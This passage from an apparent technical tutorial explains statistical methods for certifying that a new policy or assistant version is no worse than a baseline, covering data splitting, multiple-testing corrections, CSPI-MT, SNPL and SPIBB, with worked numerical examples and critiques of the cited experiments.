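Some reuse of data is harder to spot. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns to rank search results while a production system serves the users. After each interaction, the algorithm updates the new policy with the latest record, then computes a lower bound on that policy's performance from the whole log, including the records it learned from. The paper's proof gives a chance of at most 2δ of deploying a worse policy, but that conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof relies on a bound for policies chosen independently of the log. The real error rate may still be low, because the Maurer–Pontil bound the paper uses is very conservative.

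Thomas and colleagues knowingly accepted a similar leak. Their incremental algorithm, Daedalus, collects data with the best policy accepted so far, searches for a better one, tests it and repeats. The original version discards its test data each time it accepts a policy. A second version keeps the data, so its test set keeps growing. But the old test data helped decide which policy collected the newer data, and the newer data shape the next candidate, which is then tested on the old data again. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the second version after the first change of policy. They recommend it anyway, because they expect the bias to be small compared with how conservative their bound is.

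Repeated attempts raise the risk even without a leak. The guarantee for Daedalus applies to each attempt separately, so ten attempts at δ = 0.05 could have up to a 50% chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy. The risk adds up in the same way when an operator gets "No Solution Found" and asks her engineers for another version. If she also shows them the test prompts on which the last version failed, the next candidate will depend on the test data and even the guarantee for a single attempt is lost. She should collect new prompts for the next test.

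The split also has to keep related records together. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes advertising systems at Adobe that place each user's whole history in either the training, validation or test set. If one person's visits were divided between the training and test sets, a policy could do well on the test because it had learned that person's habits. The algorithm uses the validation set repeatedly to pick the best of many training rounds. This doesn't undermine a later safety test, because the validation set is part of the search for a policy and the test set is separate.

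### Predicting the result of the test

A search that ignores the coming test will often choose a candidate that fails it. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the search predict the bound that each policy would get. With Student's t, the predicted lower bound is

X̄₁ − t · s₁ / √n₂

where the average X̄₁ and standard deviation s₁ come from the search set, but n₂ is the number of records in the test set. Among the policies with a high enough predicted bound, the search picks the one with the best estimated performance. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

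This prediction is too optimistic after many tries. Suppose the operator splits 4,000 prompts into 800 for the search and 3,200 for the test. As in the earlier example, the difference between the two assistants' harmlessness marks has a standard deviation of 0.161, and the margin is 0.005. An estimated difference in the search has a standard error of about 0.0057, and the test will subtract an allowance of about 0.0047.

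The operator's engineers try twenty versions, all of which are actually slightly more than 0.005 worse than the baseline. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will look about 1.87 standard errors better than it is, which puts its estimated difference at roughly +0.0056. Its predicted bound is +0.0009, well above the −0.005 it needs. The real test protects the public by passing this candidate at most 5% of the time, but the operator has used up her test data on a candidate that had almost no chance.

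One remedy is to inflate the allowance during the search but not during the test. The general-purpose algorithm in the Seldonian preprint doubles it for the search. In the example, this raises the minimum estimated difference for a candidate from −0.0003 to +0.0044. If the estimates were exact, a version at the old threshold would have a 50% chance of passing the test, and one at the new threshold would have a 95% chance.

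The estimates are not exact, though, and a fixed factor of two doesn't adapt to the number of tries. It adds 0.0047, less than one standard error of the search, while luck typically raises the best of twenty estimates by nearly two standard errors. The unsafe version with an estimate of +0.0056 would still become the candidate. A larger factor would exclude it, but would also exclude more helpful versions that could have passed.

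Thomas and colleagues used a different remedy in 2015, which was to keep the search near the initial policy π₀ when data were scarce. They searched only among mixtures

απ + (1 − α)π₀

with α between 0 and 1. If π₀ takes an action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. They chose α by cross-validation, which divides the search set into as many as 20 parts, searches on all but one, scores the result on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. If large changes to the policy do well only on the data that suggested them, they score badly on the parts left out, and a smaller α wins.

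### How much data to give each stage

More search data make it easier to tell good versions from lucky ones, and more test data give a tighter bound. With the same 4,000 prompts, the choice looks like this:

| Search prompts | Test prompts | Standard error in the search | Allowance in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0059 |
| 800 | 3,200 | 0.0057 | 0.0047 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 |

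Cutting the search set from 800 prompts to 200 doubles the error in the search but tightens the test by only 8%. An even split makes the search more reliable, but the final allowance is then larger than the margin, so a candidate exactly as harmless as the baseline would usually fail. Thomas and colleagues offer their 20/80 split as a practical choice and don't derive it.

The best split depends on the search, since choosing between three finished assistants takes much less data than learning a treatment rule with hundreds of parameters. If the engineers used only other data to build and choose their candidate, all 4,000 prompts can go to the test. The test also needs a larger share when the operator wants a bound that holds at every sample size. The range term in the Maurer–Pontil bound is about 0.0043 with 4,000 prompts and 0.0054 with 3,200, so setting aside 800 prompts for the search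 is enough to push this term past the margin.

When the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", the cause may be too little data, a poor search or an impossible request. The Seldonian preprint gives an example of an impossible request. In an invented population of job applicants, two groups differ in average aptitude, and a user asks for a rule whose average prediction and average error are each nearly the same for both groups. No such rule exists, so the algorithm should almost always return "No Solution Found". The predicted bound can help an operator tell these causes apart. If no version was predicted to pass, she probably needs more data, better versions or a looser requirement. If the candidate was predicted to pass easily and then failed, the search probably overfitted.

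### The original experiments

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a 4 × 4 grid that an agent had to cross, the mountain-car problem, and a simulation of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. They set the error level at 5% and required a new policy to perform at least as well as the initial one. They treated an estimate of the initial policy's performance as exact, so the guarantee did not cover errors in it.

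On mountain car, they ran the search and test once on batches of 50 to 5,000 recorded runs and repeated each experiment 100 times. With 50 runs, the capped bound, which holds at every sample size, never allowed a change of policy. It allowed changes with 900 runs, and choosing α by cross-validation cut that number to 400. With 5,000 runs, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The bootstrap needed the least data, followed by Student's t.

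Daedalus, the incremental version, did better with the same amount of data. After 200 runs, the single-batch method reached an average score of about 0.6 out of 1 with Student's t or the bootstrap, while Daedalus reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each policy it accepted collected data from better regions, which tightened the bounds on even better policies.

The incremental method wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car and never in the other two domains. This supports reusing test data, at least on these problems. The evidence from advertising is weaker because it comes from only ten trials. All three domains were also small by current standards, with policies far simpler than a language model.

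The regression experiments in the Seldonian preprint show more clearly how much data a strict guarantee requires. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants and asked for a rule whose average errors for the two groups differed by at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. Ordinary regression produced a gap of 0.67 even with unlimited data, because minimising the squared error conflicts with closing the gap. The version using Hoeffding's inequality never broke the limit in 2,000 trials, but it needed about 500,000 applicants before it returned a rule more often than not. The version using Student's t needed only about 1,500, and it still broke the limit less than 5% of the time.

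They then applied the Student's t version to the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian method reduced the gap to 0.03, within its limit of 0.05, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. It returned a rule in all 43,303 repetitions, but each repetition left out just one student, so the datasets were almost identical and similar results were to be expected.

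In their insulin study, they chose among 27 ranges of dosing settings, fixed before the data came in, and divided the error level among them instead of splitting the data. This works only for a short list. With one simulated patient, a month of data was sometimes enough to find an acceptable change, and three to six months were enough for safe improvements.

### Letting the baseline decide the unclear cases

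All these methods accept or reject the candidate as a whole. If a new treatment rule clearly helps older patients but makes arbitrary changes for everyone else, those changes can cause the whole rule to be rejected. *Policy Learning with Abstention* proposes a search that keeps the baseline's decision where a change would be arbitrary.

The method handles decisions between two actions, such as treating a patient or not. It divides the search data in half. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value within some class, such as small decision trees, and collects all the policies that do nearly as well. Where one of these disagrees with the leader, the data have not settled which action is better. The method therefore turns each near-optimal policy into a version that acts where it agrees with the leader and abstains elsewhere. On the second half, it picks the version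 with the highest value, crediting each abstention with

(Y(1) + Y(0)) / 2 + p

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment and p is a small bonus. This is what a coin flip would earn on average, plus p. Abstaining therefore pays more than even the better action wherever the expected outcomes differ by less than 2p.

The baseline then fills the gaps, and the procedure runs the safety test on the resulting mixture. It repeats this for several bonuses in increasing order and returns the first mixture whose lower bound on improvement over the baseline is above zero. Because it may test k mixtures on the same data, it runs each test at an error level of δ/k. With five bonuses and δ = 0.05, this makes the allowance about 41% larger than for a single test.

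The bonus affects only the search and does not benefit patients. The search also scores an abstention as if a coin flip made the decision, but the baseline makes it and may do better or worse. The search can therefore abstain where the baseline performs badly. The safety test protects against a bad mixture because it evaluates the policy that would be deployed, but it cannot recover an improvement that the search missed.

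### Why fewer changes can be easier to certify

As in any paired comparison, the cases left to the baseline add no noise. Suppose a new assistant changes the responses to 20% of prompts. In one group (5% of all prompts), it cuts the harmful rate from 10% to 4%. In the other (15% of all prompts), the harmful rate stays at 5%, but the two assistants fail on different prompts. The overall improvement is 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. A mixture that uses the new assistant only for the first group has the same improvement without the noise from the second.

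| | Full candidate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| True improvement | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.144 | 0.081 |
| Allowance with 3,200 test prompts | 0.0042 | 0.0024 |
| Chance of passing at a margin of zero | 32% | 67% |

These figures assume independent failures and a normal bound. The operator must also use the same response for both policies wherever the mixture follows the baseline. If she generated a separate response for each policy, chance differences between the responses would reintroduce the noise.

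Returning cases to the baseline makes the resulting mixture easier to certify only when it reduces the noise by a larger proportion than the gain. If the new assistant had also made real improvements on the other 15% of prompts, returning those prompts to the baseline would have reduced the gain as well as the noise.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* compares the method with three others. Two are forms of high-confidence policy improvement, one using the capped bound and the other Student's t. The third tests the policy with the highest estimated value. The data were synthetic, with 200 to 5,000 people, five features per person, and a treatment effect that depended on two of those features. One set of experiments varied the noise and another varied how far the baseline fell short of the best policy.

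The abstaining method kept its rate of harmful replacements at or below 5%. With 1,000 people or more, it found improvements most often and had the largest average gain among accepted policies. With 500 or fewer, the simple alternative did better, probably because the abstaining method splits its search data again and must correct for running several tests, both of which matter most in small samples.

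The capped bound holds at every sample size, while the abstaining method uses a normal approximation, so the two aren't quite comparable. The Student's t form is a fairer comparison, and the abstaining method also outperformed it in the larger samples. But all the results come from one family of simulated problems with a single outcome, so they don't show how the method would perform when a mixture has to pass several guardrails at once.

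## Testing several guardrails and many candidates

An operator with ten guardrails and twenty candidates must make 200 comparisons on the same data. Adding guardrails makes a good candidate more likely to fail, while adding candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. These errors need different corrections, and using the wrong correction can lead to many more of them.

### One candidate and several guardrails

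If the operator fixes one candidate in advance and accepts it only if it passes a test on every guardrail, she can run each test at the full error level α. If the candidate leaks more private information than the margin allows, she will accept it only if the privacy test wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most α. The other tests can only reject the candidate, so they can't make a wrong acceptance more likely. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test, and Schultzberg and colleagues prove that it lets Spotify test its guardrails without correcting the error level.

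If a single candidate must pass three Seldonian tests at 5% each on fresh data, the chance of accepting it when it breaks a constraint is at most 5%, although the general definition allows 15%.

The result covers only the decision to accept. If the operator also publishes ten lower bounds, each at 95% confidence and with independent errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one is too high. She needs a correction if she wants readers to rely on all ten at once.

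Adding guardrails makes a good candidate more likely to be rejected. Suppose each test has enough data to pass a harmless candidate 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the candidate passes all k of them with probability 0.8^k, which is 51% for three guardrails, 33% for five and 11% for ten. The drop is smaller when the guardrails are positively correlated, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated.

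Dividing the error level by ten, the usual correction for running ten tests, would make it much harder for a harmless candidate to pass. Each test would pass such a candidate only about 46% of the time, and the chance of passing all ten would fall from 11% to about one in 2,000.

Schultzberg and colleagues divide the tolerated miss rate instead. If the operator accepts a 20% chance of rejecting a good candidate, each of the ten tests may miss it only 2% of the time. With a normal bound at α = 0.05, this takes about 2.2 times as much data as a single test with 80% power. Schultzberg and colleagues found no earlier discussion of this correction in the literature on online experiments, although clinical trial statisticians know it well.

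Spotify's full rule for releasing a change has four conditions:

1. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has significantly improved.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No metric has significantly deteriorated.
4. No check on the experiment itself has failed. One such check is whether the two groups have the sizes the designers planned.

The first condition does need a corrected error level. Each additional success metric raises the chance that a change with no benefit looks successful, so Spotify tests each of its S success metrics at level α/S.

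The third and fourth conditions can only block a release, so they never raise the chance of accepting a bad change. But they can raise false alarms about good ones. Let β be the tolerated chance of rejecting a good change, α₋ the total false-alarm rate of these extra tests, and G the number of guardrails. Each success and guardrail test may then miss a good change with probability at most

(β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

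With β = 0.2, α₋ = 0.05 and ten guardrails, this comes to 1.4%, and the experiment needs about 2.4 times as much data as a single test. If α₋ is as large as β, no amount of data will restore the intended power, because false alarms alone could account for all the error that β allows.

An operator has a strong reason to keep her list of guardrails short, because adding one "just in case" means she will need more data or reject more good candidates. The extra guardrail doesn't weaken her protection against the harms already on the list.

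### Choosing a winner from many candidates

All of this assumes only one candidate. With thousands, luck inflates the winner's estimate even more than it did with twenty. Suppose 2,949 candidates all sit exactly at the limit of one guardrail, with independent estimation errors. The luckiest will look about 3.5 standard errors better than it is, so it will pass a normal test at α = 0.1, which requires only 1.28.

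Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, simulated a treatment that lowered the outcome on average and a baseline policy that treated nobody. Each candidate policy treated everyone whose score was above some cutoff, but the score was unrelated to who benefited, so no candidate was better than the baseline. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain, without a safety test, replaced the baseline with a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

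The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level α by the number of comparisons N. The probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities. So if each comparison has an error probability of at most α/N, the probability of any error is at most α, however the comparisons depend on one another.

In their 2025 work on text messages, Cho and colleagues had 2,949 candidate policies and two guardrail outcomes, which makes 5,898 comparisons. Dividing α = 0.1 equally among them gives each comparison an error level of about 0.000017. The critical value, the number of standard errors that the operator subtracts from an estimate, rises from 1.28 to about 4.1. This makes the allowance for error 3.2 times as wide, and the operator would need more than ten times as much data to bring it back to its original width.

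Dividing the error rate by the 2,949 policies would be enough for safety and would give a critical value of about 4.0. Dividing by the two outcomes as well is unnecessary for safety because each policy has to pass on both. The full division makes all 5,898 bounds hold simultaneously, which is more than the accept-or-reject decision requires.

The penalty grows slowly once the list is long. With two outcomes and α = 0.1, going from 500 candidates to 2,500 raises the critical value from 3.7 to 4.1. In return, the operator can use all her data for both choosing and testing. If every bound holds, she may pick any passing candidate, including the one with the highest estimated helpfulness. But she has to count every version her engineers compared on these data, including those they threw away.

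### When correcting beats splitting

This example uses the same twenty versions of the assistant, 4,000 prompts and margin of 0.005 on harmlessness, but assumes that one version is 0.004 better than the baseline and the other nineteen are 0.005 worse. The differences in marks still have a standard deviation of 0.161, the versions' errors are independent, and α is 0.05.

With a Bonferroni correction for twenty candidates, the critical value is 2.81 and the allowance is 0.0071. The good version passes about 77% of the time.

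If the operator instead uses 800 prompts to find the version with the best harmlessness estimate, and tests only that one on the other 3,200, the allowance is 0.0047. The good version would pass about 93% of the time if tested, but the operator would select it only about 40% of the time, because one of the nineteen others often has a better estimate on 800 prompts. Its overall chance of being selected and passing is therefore a little under 40%, half its chance of passing with the Bonferroni correction.

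With thousands of candidates, splitting the data can work better than a Bonferroni correction, because the Bonferroni allowance grows with the number of candidates while the split's final test stays the same. Only the split works when the search has no fixed list of candidates, as when an algorithm adjusts a model's weights.

### Using the correlations between candidates

The Bonferroni correction has to cover the worst possible relationship between the errors, and similar candidates are far from that worst case. Suppose one rule treats the 20% of people with the highest scores and another treats the top 25%. Compared with a baseline that treats nobody, both rules change the treatment of mostly the same people, so a lucky sample of those people makes both rules look better than they are. If everyone contributes equally noisy data, the two estimated gains have a correlation of about 0.89,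 which makes testing both rules closer to running one test than two.

The sup-t correction takes this into account. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the covariance between the estimated differences for all the candidates and guardrails, which measures how their errors move together.
2. Simulate many sets of random errors from a normal distribution with that covariance. Cho and colleagues simulate 10,000 sets in the 2024 work.
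3. Divide each error by its standard deviation and record the most extreme one in the set.
4. Take as the critical value the number that this extreme exceeds in only a fraction α of the sets.

The critical value is the number of standard errors the operator subtracts from every estimate. For ten candidates at α = 0.1, the Bonferroni critical value is 2.33. The sup-t value is almost the same, 2.31, if the candidates are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 1.73, roughly the value for two or three independent candidates. With perfect correlation it would be 1.28, the same as for a single candidate, so adding duplicates would not raise it.

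Bonferroni's inequality holds at any sample size and can be combined with either a strict bound or an approximate one. Sup-t relies on the estimates being close to jointly normal and the estimated covariances being accurate, so its guarantee is asymptotic. In both papers by Cho and colleagues, the printed formulas define the sup-t critical value as a low quantile, which is negative, and then subtract it, which would raise the bound above the estimate. The method needs the absolute value of that quantile.

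### Several cutoffs on held-out data

CSPI-MT (calibrated safe policy improvement with multiple testing) combines sup-t with the 20/80 data split of *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. It guards a single outcome and applies to threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff.

The single-candidate version, CSPI, estimates each cutoff's chance of passing the test and multiplies that chance by the estimated gain. A cutoff with a gain of 0.010 and a 50% chance scores 0.0050, so it ranks below one with a gain of 0.006 and a 95% chance, which scores 0.0057. The method of Thomas and colleagues predicts only whether a candidate will pass or fail, so it would treat a narrow pass and a near-certain one alike.

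That choice still depends on a fifth of the data. CSPI-MT therefore sends several cutoffs to the test:

1. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass.
2. It lists the cutoffs with an estimated gain at least as large, ordered by how strongly their errors correlate with those of the first.
3. It goes down the list and adds a cutoff only if the predicted lower bounds of the whole set, with the larger critical value, all stay above zero.
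4. It tests the whole set on the held-out data with a sup-t correction.
5. If several cutoffs pass, it returns the one with the highest gain as estimated from all the data.

Step 2 keeps the penalty low by first adding the cutoffs that raise the critical value least. Step 5 can reuse the search data because every cutoff on the final list has already passed a joint test.

Cho and colleagues compared both versions with the method of Thomas and colleagues, adapted to estimate differences between policies. Two of the tests used synthetic data. A third used samples of 25,000 from the records of 33,797 unemployed people in France, whom an experiment had assigned to private or public job counselling. The candidate policies sent people above some age to the public programme, and the outcome was whether they found work within six months.

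At an error level of 5%, both new versions passed a policy more than twice as often as the older method with Student's t on the synthetic data, and about 50% more often on the French data. The older method with a Hoeffding-type bound never passed a policy on the synthetic data, even though at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline. In the simulation where every change was an error, all the tested methods kept their error rates within the chosen level. Cho and colleagues give that simulation's sample size as 12,000 in the text and 2,000 in a caption, so it is hard to judge how demanding the check was.

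CSPI tests only one cutoff, and it also more than doubled the pass rate on the synthetic data, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on testing several. Both versions use a doubly robust estimator, while the older method uses importance weights alone. Cho and colleagues attribute the larger gains on the synthetic data to the outcome model, which had exactly the right form there. Testing several cutoffs helped most in a simulation where the treatment had no average effect for most people, so the score was little help in choosing the cutoff.

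### Searching and testing on the same data

Cho and colleagues designed safe noisy policy learning (SNPL), a 2025 method, to avoid both splitting the data and correcting for every candidate. The method limits how much the search can depend on the data and makes a small correction for the dependence that remains.

The limit on this dependence is a property called ε-stability, from research on privacy. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be a search that involves some randomness. The search is ε-stable if, for every set E of possible results,

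Pr(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ E)

If ε is 0.001, replacing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 0.1% in relative terms. A search that keeps the candidates whose estimates pass a threshold fails this requirement, because one record can push a candidate past the threshold and change its chance of selection from zero to one.

SNPL makes the search stable by adding noise. It goes through the following steps:

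1. For each candidate, compute a lower bound on every guardrail and take the worst of them as the candidate's score. A score above zero means that the candidate looks safe on all the guardrails.
2. Draw a random threshold around zero, with a typical size of 2Bη/ε. Here η is the largest number of candidates that the search may keep, and B is a limit on how far one record can move a score.
3. Go down the list of candidates, add fresh noise with a typical size of 4Bη/ε to each score, and keep the candidate if the result is above the threshold. Stop after keeping η candidates.
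4. Compute new lower bounds for the candidates kept, using all the data and a corrected error level α′.
5. Among those whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, return the baseline.

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has longer tails than the normal. The third step is the sparse vector technique, an established privacy method, so Cho and colleagues only had to bound B to prove that their search is ε-stable.

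The corrected level comes from a comparison with fresh data. Suppose that the search picks its candidates on one dataset and the bounds use another. The chance that any bound is too high is then at most α′. On reused data it can be higher, but for a stable search with n records it is at most

α′ · exp( nε²/2 + ε√(n · ln(2/δ)/2) ) + δ

where δ is a small probability that the user may choose anywhere between 0 and α. Setting this equal to α and solving gives the corrected level:

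α′(δ) = (α − δ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n · ln(2/δ)/2) )

Cho and colleagues set ε = γ/√n, which turns the exponent into −γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/δ)/2), so it no longer depends on the sample size. In their experiments, α and γ are both 0.1. With δ = 0.001, which is close to the best possible choice, the exponent is −0.005 − 0.195 = −0.2, and α′ = 0.099 × 0.819, or about 0.081. Reusing the data therefore lowers the error level by only about a fifth.

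With ten candidates kept and two guardrails, the remaining Bonferroni correction gives a critical value of about 2.65, compared with 4.1 for the full list of 2,949. A larger γ reduces noise in the search but makes the final test stricter. Cho and colleagues recommend keeping γ below 0.5 so that roughly half of the error level remains, but by their formula γ = 0.5 reduces an error level of 0.1 to about 0.035. The pseudocode also contains an important misprint, using the original α in the final comparison with zero where the proof requires α′.

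### The text-message experiment

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on an experiment at a large technology company, which had randomly assigned each user to one of two treatments with equal probability. The baseline gave everyone the same treatment. As described earlier, the guardrails allowed no fall in retention and at most a 50% rise in cost.

The experiment had about 1.2 million records. Cho and colleagues used most of them to build the 2,949 candidates, which roughly traced the best available trade-offs between retention and cost. They reserved about 13,000 for choosing and testing. SNPL avoids splitting these reserved records between choosing and testing, but it doesn't avoid the much larger split between them and the records used to build the candidates.

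The experiment ran each method 300 times, using samples of different sizes drawn with replacement from the 13,000 records. The true value of each policy is unknown, so the experiment used estimates instead. One alternative was a Bonferroni correction over all the candidates. The other three split the sample, using 25%, 50% or 75% of it to search for a single candidate and the rest to test that candidate.

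With 12,000 records and bounds that hold at every sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, while none of the alternatives did so in more than 34%. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% larger than that of the best alternative. With asymptotic bounds, its advantage was greatest at 1,000 records, where its detection rate was about 0.3 higher than that of the next best method. At 4,000 records, the Bonferroni correction achieved a larger average gain than SNPL because its bounds were then tight enough for it to choose among all the candidates.

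SNPL and the Bonferroni correction never returned a policy that broke a guardrail, but data splitting with asymptotic bounds did when the sample was small. With 500 records or fewer, its error rate reached 0.44 when 75% of the data was used for the search. That left at most 125 records for the test, and a normal approximation can easily fail with so few.

The 0.44 error rate covers only the runs in which the method changed the policy. The formal guarantee limits errors to 10% of all runs, so the method broke it only if it changed the policy in more than 23% of runs. Either way, nearly half of the new policies it accepted were unsafe.

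### Where SNPL's advantage came from

The amount of noise in SNPL's search raises doubts about what the experiment shows. At 12,000 records, the published formulas give B ≈ 0.0029 and ε ≈ 0.0009. With η = 10, the typical noise is about 63 in the threshold and about 125 in each score, while outcomes lie between 0 and 1. A candidate that scored a full point higher than another, a very large advantage on this scale, would be at most 0.4 percentage points more likely to stay in the search.

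So whether the search selected a given candidate was close to a coin flip. It would typically have filled its ten places within the first few dozen candidates on the list, leaving most of the 2,949 unexamined. Cho and colleagues prove that the noise fades as the sample grows, but at these settings it would take nearly 190 million records to reduce the noise in the scores to a typical size of 1. They describe SNPL as choosing from "a random subset" when explaining why the Bonferroni correction overtook it.

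None of this affects SNPL's safety guarantee, but it suggests a much simpler method, which is to draw ten candidates at random before looking at the data and test them all with a Bonferroni correction. Because the choice of candidates can't depend on the data, this method needs no stability correction. The table compares the allowances on the retention guardrail at 12,000 records, using the strict bound from the SNPL paper, where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted differences.

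| Method | Candidates in the final test | Records in the final test | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni over the full list | 2,949 | 12,000 | 0.044σ + 0.011 |
| Split, 25% for the search | 1 | 9,000 | 0.027σ + 0.005 |
| Split, 75% for the search | 1 | 3,000 | 0.048σ + 0.014 |
| SNPL | up to 10 | 12,000 | 0.031σ + 0.006 |
| Ten candidates drawn at random | 10 | 12,000 | 0.031σ + 0.006 |

The last two rows match to three decimal places, so the simpler method should have done about as well as SNPL. Cho and colleagues did not include the simpler method in their comparison.

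SNPL's final allowance is also larger than the allowance of the split with a 25% search. Its advantage over that split must therefore come from testing several candidates at the end instead of one. Cho and colleagues illustrate this with a run on 500 records, in which the policy that looked safe on one half of the data failed on the other half, while one of SNPL's candidates passed. CSPI-MT already solves that problem by testing several candidates on held-out data, but the experiment tested only one candidate per split.

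The data used to test SNPL are described as having a very low signal-to-noise ratio, as small as 0.008. The ratio is the gap between a policy's value and a guardrail's limit, divided by the standard error. The 0.008 is the minimum over all candidates and both guardrails, so it describes only the candidate closest to a limit, and any long list of similar policies will contain one that is very close. To pass SNPL's strict test, a candidate's estimate had to clear both limits by at least 3.4 standard errors. SNPL almost always found such a candidate among ten chosen nearly at random, so strong candidates must have been common.

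### A simulation in which SNPL did worse

Cho and colleagues also report a simulation in which the minimum ratio was 0.137, compared with about 0.002 for the text messages at the same sample size of 1,000. Each candidate treated people who were below a cutoff on one of five scores. The first outcome was the goal and was not allowed to fall, and the second had to stay above 90% of its baseline. All the methods used asymptotic bounds. The table gives their detection rates over 300 runs and the average gain for the longest list.

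| Method | 500 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 2,500 candidates | Average gain with 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for the search | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.051 |
| Split, 50% for the search | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.396 | 0.040 |
| Split, 75% for the search | 0.206 | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.018 |
| Bonferroni | 0.626 | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.036 |
| SNPL | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.200 | 0.024 |

With 2,500 candidates, the Bonferroni correction found a new policy in 54.3% of runs and SNPL in 20.0%. The split with a 25% search had the largest average gain, although it changed the policy slightly less often than the Bonferroni correction. SNPL's detection rate barely changed with the number of candidates, as expected if it examined only a few each time.

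The Bonferroni correction did this well even though a fifth of the candidates are the same rule. One of the five scores is never positive and the cutoffs run from 0 to 1, so every candidate that uses that score treats everyone. Bonferroni corrects for each of these candidates separately, while sup-t would have counted them as one.

No method made an error in this simulation, but it was a weak test of safety on the second guardrail. The second outcome averages at least 0.5 under any policy, and its floor was about 0.48, so no candidate could violate the requirement. The data could still fail to show that a candidate met it.

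Cho and colleagues attribute the reversal to the stronger signal and say they designed SNPL for long lists with weak signals. The noise calculation suggests instead that SNPL does well when good candidates are so common that almost any ten will include one. An operator rarely knows this in advance. If she believes good candidates are common, because her engineers built the list carefully from other data, she can draw a few at random and test them without SNPL.

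She has even less reason to use SNPL for her twenty assistants. Cho and colleagues' rule of thumb for η would have SNPL keep only one of the twenty, chosen almost at random, whereas a Bonferroni correction would let her test them all on the full 4,000 prompts.

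## Learning policies that keep to the baseline where data are thin

The procedures described so far test finished candidate policies. Another group of methods restricts the policies that an algorithm may learn, so that the policy it returns is, with high probability, not much worse than the baseline. The operator then needs no held-out safety test.

These methods usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. In each state, a policy picks an action, which yields a reward and leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

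### Copying the baseline's probabilities

Ordinary learning from a log estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies, then finds the best policy in the estimated model. This favours actions that the log contains only a few times, because a few lucky outcomes can make such an action look excellent. To prevent this, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a method known as SPIBB:

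1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the log.
2. If the count is no higher than a threshold N, copy the baseline's probability for that action.
3. Give the rest of the probability in that state to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
4. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Here is a state with three actions and a threshold of 20.

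| Action | Times in the log | Estimated value | Baseline | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 41 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 7 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

SPIBB moves a probability of 0.5 from A to B, for an estimated gain of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The estimate for C doesn't affect this gain, because SPIBB takes C as often as the baseline does. If C's true value is 0.40 and the other estimates are right, ordinary learning would lower the policy's value from 0.62 to 0.40, while SPIBB would raise it to 0.67.

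SPIBB keeps taking C a tenth of the time even if C looks bad. A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This variant has no proven guarantee, but in the experiments of Laroche and colleagues it was even safer than the original and usually improved more.

One of those experiments used a 5 × 5 grid on which the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated it 100,000 times and averaged the scores from the worst 1% of repetitions. Even that average was no worse than the baseline, with a slight exception for low thresholds and logs of only ten runs.

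SPIBB requires the baseline's probabilities, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends it to cases where the operator has to estimate them from the log. SPIBB's reliance on counting how often each prompt and response occur together is a harder limit, because an assistant's log rarely contains the same pair twice. SPIBB would therefore copy the baseline almost everywhere unless the operator grouped prompts and responses into a few types.

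### How much loss the guarantee allows

SPIBB guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value in every state is at least the baseline's minus a slack of

(4 · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest absolute value a policy can have. The original theorem also subtracts the estimated gain from the slack, so a large enough estimated gain would guarantee a real improvement.

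The slack is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold N, so quadrupling N halves it. But a higher threshold makes SPIBB copy the baseline in more places, until the new policy is identical to the baseline.

The factor 1/(1 − γ), often called the horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 20 steps to 100 and makes the slack five times as large, even if V_max stays the same. The slack grows because small errors in the estimated model add up over those steps. Laroche and colleagues point out that this growth is linear, while the data needed by methods based on importance weights can grow exponentially with the horizon.

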